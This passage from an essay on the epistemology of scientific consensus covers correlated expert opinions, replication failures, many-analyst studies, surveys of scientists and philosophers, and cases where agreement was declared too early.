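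Solomon also doubts the value of consensus meetings, such as those the US National Institutes of Health held for more than thirty years. They help publicise findings and give them official standing, but in Solomon's view they don't speed up discovery or make the conclusions more secure. In 1994 the panel at one of these meetings recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the bacterium, after clinical trials had already shown that the treatment worked.

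Oreskes mostly advises outsiders on whom to believe, while Solomon mostly advises scientists on how to divide their efforts, so both could be right. Agreement is stronger evidence when nobody was trying to produce it. The geneticists of 1956 wanted to appear united, so the public could learn very little about radiation from their agreement.

Solomon and Oreskes do disagree about history. Solomon thinks that many past agreements came from an accidental combination of influences, as in the ulcer case. If such accidents are common, the institutions Oreskes describes filter out bias less well than she hopes.

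Miller raises a different problem for Oreskes, who has defended the consensus on climate change by pointing to the theory's successful predictions, its explanatory power and the convergence of evidence for it. These would be equally good reasons to believe the theory if only a minority of scientists accepted it, so the consensus adds nothing to them. That seems right for someone who can assess the evidence directly. For everyone else, agreement among people who have assessed it is still useful information, if they assessed it separately.

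### What a hundred opinions are worth

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how reliable a majority can be. If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time and judge independently, the number who are right will average 60.6, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 4.9. A majority needs 51 judges, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

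Now suppose that half the time all the judges copy one of their number. The majority is then right only as often as that judge is:

0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.79

The majority's error rate has risen from 2% to 21%, although each judge is still right 60% of the time. If a shared bias instead made each judge right only 40% of the time, the majority would be wrong in 98% of cases even if the judges voted independently, and adding judges would raise the error rate further. Miller points out that it is often unclear whether real experts meet either of Condorcet's conditions.

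The philosopher Alvin Goldman applied the same idea to experts. Another expert's agreement counts only if that expert would have been more likely to agree had the claim been true than had it been false. If disciples repeat whatever their guru says, a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's opinion. When a judge who is right 60% of the time endorses a claim, the odds that it is true are multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If twenty such judges reach the same verdict independently, the odds are multiplied by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, but if nineteen of them just copy the first, the odds are multiplied by only 1.5.

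Most experts neither copy each other completely nor work in isolation. Statisticians measure the overlap between their errors by a correlation, r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Suppose that n people each estimate a quantity, that every estimate has the same variance σ², and that every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

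An average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that would be equally informative:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation r of 0.2, 100 opinions are equivalent to only m = 100/20.8 ≈ 4.8 independent ones. Recruiting more people barely helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is 5 here. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces 100 opinions to the equivalent of about 50. The near-unanimity of the 153 climate experts in the survey by Myers and colleagues is therefore much weaker evidence than 153 separate investigations would be. AI models that learned from similar text may share errors in the same way.

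Goldman's view can make discussion look harmful, since people who talk to each other no longer judge independently. Miller objects that large groups learn more by dividing the work and criticising the results, even though the members then depend on one another. The formula leaves out this benefit because it treats each person's accuracy as fixed, whereas a critic who finds a mistake makes everyone's opinions more accurate as well as more alike.

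Studies that share a flaw can all be wrong together, so the weight of evidence can't be measured by counting papers. By the late 1990s, dozens of observational studies suggested that women who took hormones after menopause had a third to a half less heart disease than other women. In 2002, a trial that randomly assigned 16,608 women to a common combination of hormones or a placebo found slightly more heart disease among those who took the hormones. Women who chose to take hormones had tended to be richer and healthier already, which biased many of the earlier studies in the hormones' favor. More studies of that kind would have repeated the error. Perrin's measurements of Avogadro's number, by contrast, were convincing because many of them could not have gone wrong in the same way.

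Anyone weighing a body of research has to group the studies by their possible sources of error. Studies with the same data, instrument or sponsor belong together, and one result from a new method may deserve more weight than ten more from an old one.

### The dispute over the word "consensus"

John Hawks's *Consilience, convergence, and consensus* summarises an April 2025 editorial in which Holden Thorp, the editor of the journal *Science*, proposed that people say "convergence of evidence" instead of "scientific consensus". Thorp thought that the public takes "consensus" to mean the result of an opinion poll, whereas scientists mean that "evidence from independent lines of inquiry leads collectively toward the same conclusion". He cited the communication researcher Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who had observed that opponents can easily discredit an appeal to consensus by finding a few scientists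 who disagree.

The biochemist William Reville supported the proposal in The Irish Times' *Scientific consensus is not a fruitful concept* (2025). His example was the finding, from many kinds of study, that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella does not cause autism. If a new study did find a link, opponents of vaccination would announce that the consensus was broken. Reville thought they could not say this about convergence, because they would still have to explain why so many earlier studies had found no link. Dinerstein agreed in *'Scientific Consensus'* (2025), and compared the evidence on heart disease to streams that flow into one river, because anyone who disputes the overall conclusion has to account for every line of evidence.

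Reville's argument succeeds against people who think a consensus must be unanimous, but few researchers define it that way. Miller says there is a consensus that HIV causes AIDS, even though a few scientists still deny it. If 100 people each have a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them accept it is only 0.6%. If the public learned to expect some dissent, a single dissenter would damage a consensus no more than a single contrary study damages convergence.

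The anthropologist Hawks doubted that the new term would be an improvement. Researchers in one field often share teachers, funders and reviewers, and they choose similar tests, so their evidence may converge because they approached the question in the same way. He preferred "consilience", the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell's word for agreement between quite different kinds of evidence. Darwin's case for evolution, for example, drew on animal breeding, geology and the distribution of species.

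4 gravitons' *There Is No Shortcut to Saying What You Mean*, a post on a physics blog, found this objection unconvincing, since things can only converge if they come from different directions. The post instead objected to Thorp's proposal because "consensus" and "convergence of evidence" describe different things. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, many physicists expected it to find supersymmetry, a proposed set of partners for the known particles, but it has found none. The physicists were relying on their experience of which kinds of theory tend to work, so "consensus" described the situation accurately and "convergence of evidence" would not have. The post also argued that journalists who cannot judge the evidence, but know what most of the responsible scientists think, should report that.

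This seems to be the better view. Converging evidence gives scientists a reason to agree, and outsiders often learn about the convergence through the scientists' consensus. A health official who says "convergence of evidence" instead of "consensus" is still asking to be believed, unless they also describe the evidence. If Thorp's proposal led people to name the separate lines of evidence and explain why they are independent, it would help readers check the claim.

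### Asking scientists what they think

Researchers have usually counted how many scientists accept a claim by reading papers or sending out questionnaires. Oreskes searched the abstracts of papers on global climate change and found none that rejected the human contribution. Two sociologists, Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman, wrote a program that looks for rival camps in the network of citations between papers. Critics replied that a citation may express disagreement, and that separating supportive citations from critical ones changes how the camps look.

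*Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* describes an attempt, led from Durham University, to make polling scientists quick and repeatable. In June 2023, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries. Nearly all the emails came from someone at the recipient's own institution, and each linked to a single statement, that science has established "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. Scientists could choose one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Of those emailed, 6,807 (34%) replied, compared with 25% in the survey of climate opinion by Myers and colleagues.

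Overall, 93.2% agreed or strongly agreed. This looks low for a claim that hardly any scientist disputes. Ignorance of medicine doesn't explain it, because physicists agreed at almost the same rate (93.5%). Some scientists may think that nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt. One respondent objected that a virus triggers COVID-19 but that lifestyle and other illnesses are also causes. Others may have been careless or enjoyed being contrary.

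The wording clearly mattered in Argentina, where only 78% of scientists at the national research council agreed with the original statement. Six months later, the researchers asked scientists there about a Spanish statement that translates as "Scientific evidence shows us that COVID-19 is caused by a virus." Of the 143 who replied, 127 strongly agreed, 15 agreed and one was neutral. The council's scientists may have found "beyond reasonable doubt" awkward in the first survey, or thought the question was philosophical because a philosopher had sent the invitation. They were probably not unusually sceptical about the virus.

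Even among those 143 replies, the level of consensus depends on how the answers are counted. Agreement is 99% if neutral answers count as failures to agree, 100% if they are left out, and 89% if only "strongly agree" counts. Vickers and colleagues therefore recommend comparing surveys that use the same method. If only about 93% of scientists say it is beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19, a similar result for another claim would indicate a solid consensus.

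They also used their figures to assess petitions. More than a thousand people with scientific or technical qualifications have signed a statement doubting Darwin's theory of evolution. There are at least ten million scientists in the world if the definition is broad enough to include the surgeons and engineers who signed, so a thousand dissenters is compatible with 99.99% agreement. The statement doesn't show that agreement is actually that high, because nobody asked the people who didn't sign.

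Two claims can have similar levels of agreement among scientists but very different evidence. In February 2024, the group used the same method to ask astrobiologists whether at least basic life is likely to exist beyond Earth. About 45% of the 1,176 people they contacted replied, and 86.5% of those agreed. That is within seven percentage points of the result for COVID-19. Researchers have isolated the COVID-19 virus, photographed it and sequenced its genes, but nobody has ever observed extraterrestrial life, so the astrobiologists were judging what is likely from the number of planets and the chemistry of life.

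The project continues as C-SCOPE, the Centre for Scientific Community Opinion Polling and Evaluation. More than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to take part in its 2024–27 phase. The larger network should let researchers compare regions and track how opinions change.

### Successful theories that turned out to be false

Even a perfect survey would only measure what scientists think now, and scientists have often been wrong. In 1981 the American philosopher Larry Laudan turned this observation into an argument against *scientific realism*, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true. Realists argue that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not close to the truth. Laudan replied with a list of theories that succeeded for a time but whose central objects do not exist:

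- The French physicist Laplace treated heat as a fluid, called caloric, and used this theory to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound, which was about 15% too low.
- Augustin Fresnel treated light as a wave in an invisible medium, the ether. His theory implied that there should be a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow, which seemed absurd until an experiment revealed one.

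If success was a poor guide to truth in these cases, Laudan argued, today's successful theories may be just as false.

Realists usually answer that the parts of these theories that produced the successes have survived. Physicists still use Fresnel's equations, though they no longer believe in the ether. Engineers still rely on Newton's laws, which follow from Einstein's theory as an approximation for slow objects in weak gravity. This answer works well for the equations, but it is less helpful for identifying in advance which parts of a theory will survive. Fresnel's contemporaries could hardly imagine a wave without a medium, so they would have regarded the ether as one of the parts that produced the theory's success.

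In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the American philosopher Kyle Stanford shifted the argument from theories to the people who devise them. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out every alternative they can think of. This method works only if they have thought of the true theory, and Stanford argued that they frequently had not. Darwin, for example, supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass that part's traits on to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material.

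Suppose a researcher gives theory A a probability of 0.4, theories B and C 0.2 each, and leaves 0.2 for theories nobody has thought of. An experiment then gives a result that is certain if A is true, impossible if B or C is true, and 50% likely if the true theory is one nobody has thought of. The probability of A rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. A researcher who ignored the unknown theories would be certain of A.

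One response is that modern science is much better at finding alternatives. The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach estimated in 2011 that at least 80% of all scientific work had been done since 1950, whereas most of Laudan's examples are much older. More people with more varied backgrounds should also think of more theories, which is one of Miller's reasons for wanting diversity. Stanford disagrees, because scientists today depend on grants that their colleagues award, and cautious reviewers may discourage the strangest ideas.

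### Vickers's rule and its exceptions

In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), Vickers proposes a rule for picking out lasting claims without judging the evidence for each one. At least 95% of the relevant scientists must be willing to state the claim as a fact, without hedging, and their community must be large, international and diverse in its perspectives. Vickers argues that no claim that met both conditions has ever been overturned. The rule covers individual claims, such as that smoking causes cancer, and many whole theories would not pass it.

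Geologists in different countries disagreed about continental drift, a case that critics of science often cite because those who believed that continents stay in place turned out to be wrong. From the 1930s to the 1950s, geologists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss drift, while those in South Africa were more open to it. Some opponents may also have exaggerated their views. The American geologist Arthur Mirsky later admitted that he had opposed drift more strongly in public than he really did, to needle its supporters. *Mapping (very) social epistemology* notes that the scientific community may never have been united against Wegener. The case is therefore not an exception to the rule, though a poll of American geologists alone might have made it look like one.

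The case of ulcers is less clear. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* lists it as one where the expert consensus was wrong, whereas *Mapping (very) social epistemology* describes the response to the bacterial theory as mixed and arguably appropriate. Part of the old view survives, since acid does contribute to ulcers, but the assumption that bacteria could not live in the stomach and cause them was wrong. Nobody polled doctors about that assumption in 1980, so it is impossible to say whether 95% would have called it a fact.

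Nineteenth-century physicists were extremely confident that the ether existed. Kelvin said in 1884 that it was the one thing they were sure of, and more than 95% of physicists might well have agreed in a poll that year. Vickers can reply that the community was small and that most of its members had been trained in a few European traditions. This reply is reasonable but makes the rule harder to test. If only the science of the past several decades has been diverse enough to qualify, few of the qualifying claims have had much time to be proven wrong.

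Perhaps the most troubling example is the miscounting of human chromosomes. In 1923 the American zoologist Theophilus Painter reported 48, and researchers in several countries confirmed it. Some had counted 47 in men, but by the 1940s textbooks generally gave 48 as a fact. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, working in Sweden, used a new technique that spread the chromosomes apart, and counted 46. They mentioned that colleagues had earlier abandoned a study of liver cells because they kept counting 46 chromosomes and could not find all 48.

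A poll would have found geneticists all over the world in agreement on the number of human chromosomes, though a defender of the rule could say that the relevant community was only the very few people who had actually counted them. The other geneticists were relying on that handful of counts, most from thin slices of tissue in which the chromosomes lay tangled together. By the formula for correlated opinions, the agreement of hundreds of geneticists carried little more weight than those few counts. The rule would be safer if it also required several independent methods, as Miller's condition on evidence does.

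The 95% threshold is also hard to apply. The claim that a virus causes COVID-19 is about as secure as any in medicine, yet agreement with it was 93.2% in the survey Vickers led, and 78% or over 99% in Argentina, depending on the wording. Anyone who applies the rule has to decide what counts as stating a fact and allow for noise in the survey.

The absence of known exceptions is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 30 independent claims had met the rule and none had failed, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, because a 10% rate would leave about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of seeing no failures. A fairer test would be to record now which claims meet the rule, before anyone knows which will survive. C-SCOPE could do this with its surveys. Both sides of the argument would take part, since the Durham network's member list, under the name IASC, included Stanford as the representative of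 the University of California, Irvine.

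## Where science does not produce agreement

Few of the claims in scientific journals would pass Vickers's 95% test. Most rest on one study by one team, and many fail when another team repeats the study. Some questions stay open because no experiment bears on them, and some findings persuade nearly all scientists but not the public. These failures have different causes, and they don't all count against the idea that inquiry leads people to agree.

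### Findings that do not hold up

In 2012 a group of psychologists called the Open Science Collaboration began repeating 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. They used the original materials and samples large enough to have a good chance of detecting the original effects. A result is usually called *statistically significant* if a result at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Almost all the original results were significant. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that only 36% of the replications were significant in the same direction, and that the replication effects were about half as large as the originals. The New York Times (2026) gives a success rate of 39%, the share of replications that the replicating teams judged to have matched the original result.

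Biologists did no better with laboratory research on cancer. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) reports that 40% of 97 positive results held up when a 2021 project repeated the experiments, and that the typical effect in the repeats was 85% smaller than the original.

The largest programme so far is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which the American defence research agency DARPA funded. It involved 865 researchers and sampled claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, all published between 2009 and 2018. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises three separate checks:

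| Check | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, same analysis | 143 | 54% gave precisely the published result, 74% at least roughly |
| Same data, other reasonable analyses | 100 | 34% of reanalyses gave nearly the same estimate, 74% the same conclusion |
| Same question, new data | 164 | 49% gave a significant result in the same direction |

The first check should be the easiest to pass, but researchers could get the data for only 24% of the 600 papers they examined. They reproduced 77% of results exactly when a paper's authors had shared both data and code, but only 11% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

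Journals have since tightened their rules on sharing, with mixed results. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes checks on 64 articles that one leading journal published in 2024 and 2025. Teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles from the final dataset but only 28% from the raw data, because the steps in between, such as excluding participants and constructing variables, were hard to retrace.

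In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) repeated studies with new data, after registering their plans in advance and having other researchers review them. Most of the replications had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The median correlation still fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so the typical effect explained about 1% of the variation in an outcome instead of about 6%. For roughly one paper in ten, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

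Results like these can occur without anyone cheating. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their studies detect a true effect 40% of the time. They will get 40 true positives, plus 45 false positives because 5% of the 900 false hypotheses will reach significance by chance. If journals publish only these 85 positive results, excellent replications would confirm about 41 of them, or 48%. The numbers in this example are invented, but published research does favor positive results. In 200 of the SCORE papers, 90% of the claims were significant.

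The same filter makes true effects look larger than they are, because a small study of a modest effect reaches significance mainly when chance exaggerates the effect. Findings that only just reach significance are the least likely to replicate. Even if such an estimate were exactly right, a new study of the same size would have only a 50% chance of reaching significance, and most such estimates are too high. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) estimates their chance of replicating at between 10% and 25%, depending on the field, in a model that assumes no manipulation of data.

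The headline figure of 49% also depends on how replication success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling the original and new data, which favours the original claim because the evidence for it is included in the test. The lowest came from checking whether the original estimate fell within the replication's margin of error. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) finds that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for any of these criteria to be reliable.

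### One dataset, many answers

Researchers can also disagree when they have the same evidence. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. Of the teams' 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that the data could not test it. The organisers recorded every analytical decision, but those decisions explained very little of the spread.

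Some differences of this kind arise because teams answer different questions without noticing. In *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, Kowall, Ahrenfeldt and colleagues (2025) asked 16 groups whether marital status influences the incidence of heart disease and stroke. The groups' estimates of the risk for people who had never married ranged from 0.72 to 1.31 times the risk for married people living with their partner. Groups that followed healthy people over time got 0.95 to 1.31. Groups that wholly or partly compared people at a single moment, including those already ill, got 0.72 to 1.02.

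One team then changed one choice at a time. Switching from a snapshot to following people over time moved the estimate from 0.76 to 1.10, whereas trying every group's list of background factors, such as age, smoking and education, kept it between 1.10 and 1.16. If the groups thought they differed mainly in statistical technique, they had in effect argued over the wrong thing. Two organisers of the immigration study likewise agreed with a critic that researchers need to specify hypotheses more carefully (Breznau and Rinke, 2023, *Reply to Engzell*).

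Researchers can also get different results because they prepare the data differently. Huntington-Klein, Portner and McCarthy (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, had 146 teams estimate the effect of a policy three times. At first, the middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. When the teams were all told to use the same research design, the span rose to 4.0, partly because teams didn't follow the instructions. It fell to 2.4 only when the organisers also gave them data they had already cleaned.

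Researchers also disagree about whether the analysts' politics matter. Before the immigration study began, its organisers asked participants whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, report that teams in favour of immigration found more positive effects of immigration on support for social policies, and teams against it found more negative ones. Five design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. Auspurg and Brüderl reply in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* that a coding error excluded four teams that didn't fit the pattern, and that the effect is no longer significant when those teams are included. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking*, Borjas and Breznau deny that there was any error.

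Only a few teams opposed immigration, so a handful of cases can decide the result. The claim of bias is therefore at best unproven. Like the teams, the two sides of this argument have the same data and disagree about how to analyse it.

The immigration study probably exaggerates how often this happens. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Aczel and colleagues had at least five analysts recheck each of SCORE's 100 papers. A quarter of the reanalyses were inconclusive or found no effect, but only 2% reached the opposite conclusion.

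### Failure or an early stage

Peirce claimed that people will agree if they investigate a question far enough, and a single published study is not much investigation. His claim would be doubtful if people stayed just as divided while evidence on the same question accumulated. In at least some cases, their opinions have moved closer together. Hundreds of experiments had seemed to show ego depletion, the idea that exerting self-control on one task leaves people with less of it for the next. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. In 2021, a second project with 36 laboratories also found almost nothing, though its leader, Kathleen Vohs, had earlier published evidence for the idea. Some supporters still defend it, but far fewer psychologists now take it for granted.

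Researchers often know more than journals publish. In SCORE, groups of people who read the papers predicted with 76% to 78% accuracy whether findings would replicate. An outsider who counts published claims will therefore overestimate how many of them researchers in the field believe.

But the early stage may never end. Even with hundreds of volunteers and military funding, SCORE attempted replications for only 164 of its 3,900 papers. Researchers never try to replicate most findings, and their careers depend more on new results than on repeating old ones. The millions of studies that nobody repeats are not evidence of convergence.

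What social science studies may also change over time, unlike the speed of light in Peirce's example, so it may lack the external permanency he described. Tyner and colleagues ask how to repeat a 2009 study that showed Americans a picture of President Obama. A new study could show Obama, who is now a former president, or the current president, who is a different man. If the effect has disappeared, the first study might have been wrong, or people might have changed.

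### Questions that experiments do not decide

Researchers who share methods and criticise one another freely may still have no observation that can settle their disagreement. Philosophy is the clearest example. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), David Chalmers argues that philosophers have not converged on answers to the big questions, and so cannot have collectively converged on the truth. Physicists, chemists and mathematicians have converged much more on the big questions in their fields.

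Chalmers and David Bourget asked philosophers directly in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 people answered. These are the shares who accepted or leaned towards each view:

| Question | Views |
|---|---|
| Does God exist? | No 67%, yes 19% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 52%, no 32% |
| Is there free will? | Yes, and it is compatible with determinism 59%; yes, and it is not 19%; no 11% |
| What is truth? | Correspondence 51%, deflationary 25%, epistemic 10% |
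| Are successful scientific theories roughly true? | Realism 72%, anti-realism 15% |

*Deflationary* accounts hold that calling a claim true adds nothing to asserting it, and Peirce's account is an *epistemic* one. Even the view that an external world exists and people can know about it had only about 80% support, whereas climate experts agree almost unanimously that humans are causing warming.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the survey picked questions on which philosophers were known to differ. It also leaves out questions that used to belong to philosophy. People once studied motion and the mind as parts of philosophy, and when they found reliable ways to answer such questions, physics and psychology became separate subjects. Chalmers grants that this explains some of the difference, but the questions left in philosophy are old and central, and they remain open.

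Chalmers accepts that philosophers have learned things. They have found new arguments, drawn finer distinctions and shown what each view commits its supporters to. But someone who dislikes the conclusion of a philosophical argument can nearly always reject one of its premises. Physicists can do something similar by blaming the apparatus, as Duhem pointed out, but their colleagues can then test the apparatus, while there is often no such test for a premise about free will.

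When no observation can settle a question, physicists disagree much as philosophers do. In 2025 *Nature* asked more than 1,100 physicists which interpretation of quantum mechanics they preferred. The traditional Copenhagen interpretation got 36% and many-worlds got 15%, with the rest divided among other views. The main interpretations predict the same results for every experiment anyone has been able to do. Philosophers' disagreements therefore seem to come more from a lack of deciding observations than from any special failing of philosophers. Mills (2021), in *Manufacturing Consensus*, argues that consensus is the exception even within science, since it is missing from young fields, much of social science and parts of physics.

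### How much evidence is enough

Values are another source of disagreement that experiments can't remove. They enter science most obviously when people decide what to study, but the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that they also affect which claims scientists accept. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be.

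Let *p* be the probability that a chemical is harmful, *M* the cost of missing a real harm, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Calling the chemical harmful has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If someone considers missing a harm nine times as bad as a false alarm, their threshold for calling something harmful is a 10% probability. The threshold is 50% for someone who considers the two mistakes equally bad. If both people put the probability at 30%, they will reach different verdicts even though they agree about the evidence.

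The philosopher Heather Douglas showed in 2000 how this can happen inside a study, using the example of dioxin, a toxic by-product of making some chemicals and bleaching paper. In 1978 researchers at Dow Chemical reported on rats that had eaten dioxin for two years, counting liver cancers in 11 of the 49 females on the highest dose. In 1990 a panel of pathologists working for the paper industry looked at the same slides and counted liver cancers in 4 of 45.

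Some growths on such slides are borderline. Suppose a pathologist thinks one of them has a 30% chance of being malignant. By the thresholds above, a pathologist who mainly fears missing a carcinogen will record a cancer, and one who worries equally about missing a carcinogen and causing needless regulation will record a benign growth. Later readers of the table see only a number, with no sign that a value judgement helped produce it. The 1990 panel also used newer criteria for classifying tumours, so the lower count doesn't prove that the industry's money influenced it.

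The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. This works well for a study's final conclusion but less well for the hundreds of small decisions along the way, because nobody can attach a probability to each one and carry it through the analysis. A practical compromise is to make the borderline decisions both ways and publish both results. Readers with different values could then see whether their disagreement affects the result.

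### How far people trust scientists

A survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries, led by Viktoria Cologna and Niels Mede, suggests that most people do not distrust scientists in general, which is one possible reason for rejecting scientific findings. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), according to the University of Bath, one of the participating institutions. Of those surveyed, 78% thought scientists were qualified, 57% thought they were honest, and 56% thought they cared about people's well-being. Trust was highest in Egypt and India and lowest in Albania.

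The United States ranked twelfth for trust in scientists, ahead of most of Europe, although Americans are deeply divided by party over climate change. Evidently people can trust scientists in general and still reject a particular finding. Conservatives trusted scientists less in North America and parts of Europe, but not worldwide, so the difference probably has more to do with what political leaders in those places say than with conservatism itself.

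People were less impressed by how scientists listen, and only 42% believed scientists pay attention to the views of others. Many also thought too much scientific effort goes into military technology. These complaints are about priorities, on which scientists have no special authority.

### Whether people protect their group's beliefs

If Kahan is right that people form some beliefs to keep their place in a group, people who reason better should be better at reaching their group's conclusion, and education would not end the disagreement between groups.

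In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan and colleagues tested how well 1,111 American adults interpreted data. Some of them saw results for a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 improved and 75 got worse, and of those who didn't, 107 improved and 21 got worse. The cream did harm, since 75% of users improved compared with 84% of the others, but it looks good at a glance because 223 is the biggest number. People who were good with numbers were more likely to see that the cream did harm.

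Other participants saw the same figures presented as results for cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The right answer suited one party or the other, depending on how the researchers labelled the columns, and participants were more likely to find it when it suited their own side. The advantage was about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the most numerate, who seemed to do the harder calculation mainly when they disliked the easy answer.

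This experiment's result fits the finding that well-educated Democrats and Republicans disagree more about climate change than less educated ones do, but it has not fully replicated. A larger preregistered study by Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) found little sign that numeracy widened the gap. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pointed out a deeper problem in 2020. Someone who already believes, for whatever reason, that gun bans reduce crime has grounds to check carefully a table that seems to show the opposite. Scientists treat surprising results the same way. To show that group loyalty affects people's reasoning, an experiment must separate it from their prior beliefs, and most such experiments don't.

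Evidence about consensus messages also counts against a strong version of Kahan's view. If people mainly defended their group, conservatives should reject the message that scientists agree about climate change, or even become more skeptical. In the 27-country experiment by Većkalov and colleagues, people on the right corrected their estimates of scientific agreement at least as much as others did, and changed their own beliefs no less. Group loyalty probably matters for some people on a few highly political subjects. Ordinary differences in whom people trust could explain much of the remaining disagreement.

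### Misleading people with genuine studies

People who reason well can still reach wrong conclusions if someone else selects the evidence they see. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". Tobacco companies shared their own research selectively. They also searched independent scientists' work for genuine studies that happened to find no link between smoking and disease, or that pointed to other causes, and sent summaries to doctors and journalists.

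James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner modelled this in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020). They extended the simulated communities of scientists described earlier with policymakers, who read results but run no experiments, and a propagandist, who passes on only the results that favour the worse option. The policymakers often became confident that the worse option was better while the scientists settled on the truth.

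A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose there are 100 small studies of whether a product causes cancer, and it does. Each study has a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer, so about 30 point to the wrong one. A minister with no opinion, who starts at even odds, reads ten of the studies at random and finds that seven point to cancer and three point the other way. Each study changes the odds by a factor of 7/3, and the three contrary studies cancel three of the seven. The remaining four raise the odds that the product causes cancer to (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1.

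The manufacturer then sends the minister the other 27 misleading studies. The minister now has 7 studies suggesting that the product causes cancer and 30 suggesting that it doesn't. If the minister takes every study at face value, the odds that the product causes cancer fall to (3/7)²³, about 3 in a billion. Scientists who have read all 100 studies are almost certain that it causes cancer.

Larger studies are a good defence. If researchers combined the same data into four studies, each 25 times the size, each study would have only about a 0.4% chance of pointing the wrong way, and there would be a 98% chance that the manufacturer had no misleading study to send. Weatherall and colleagues therefore favour paying for a few large studies over many small ones. The minister could also ask how many studies exist, because 30 misleading results look like strong evidence among 37 studies but would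 be expected by chance among 100.

### Announcing agreement too early

Scientific institutions have also given people reasons for doubt. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics tried to prevent peanut allergies by advising parents not to give peanuts to children at high risk of allergies before the age of three. It had little evidence for this and withdrew the advice in 2008. A British trial published in 2015 randomly assigned 640 high-risk infants to eat peanut products or avoid them. By the age of five, 17% of those who had avoided peanuts were allergic to them, compared with 3% of those who had eaten them, so the academy's advice had probably caused some peanut allergies.

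In March 2020 the World Health Organization stated as fact that COVID-19 was not airborne, which gave people no reason to open windows. That July, 239 scientists signed an appeal asking health authorities to recognise that the virus could spread through the air indoors, and the organisation gradually accepted their view.

Mills's main example is the origin of the COVID-19 virus. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* stating that experts "overwhelmingly conclude" that the virus came from wildlife, and condemning other suggestions as conspiracy theories. At the time, scientists had known of the virus for less than two months, no official investigation had begun, and nobody had found an animal that passed it to people. Peter Daszak, who organised the letter, did not disclose that the group he led had funded research at the Wuhan laboratory under suspicion. Social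 media companies then removed posts that contradicted the letter.

Mills follows the philosopher Stephen Turner in distinguishing a *scientific consensus*, a stable body of belief that researchers build on for years, from a *consensus of scientists*, a collective opinion that experts give on request. Mills thinks journals are right to ignore people who deny that the Earth goes round the Sun, because nobody could do astronomy while answering every such objection. An opinion formed in a few weeks does not deserve the same protection. It would also fail Miller's conditions, since the evidence was thin and one of the people organising the agreement had a stake in it.

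Mills's case is weaker where he emphasizes emails in which the biologist Kristian Andersen first raised the possibility that someone had engineered the virus and, four days later, dismissed such ideas as "crackpot". Andersen said that new data had changed his mind, which can happen in four days. And ruling out engineering does not rule out a leak, because a natural virus can also escape from a laboratory that has collected it.

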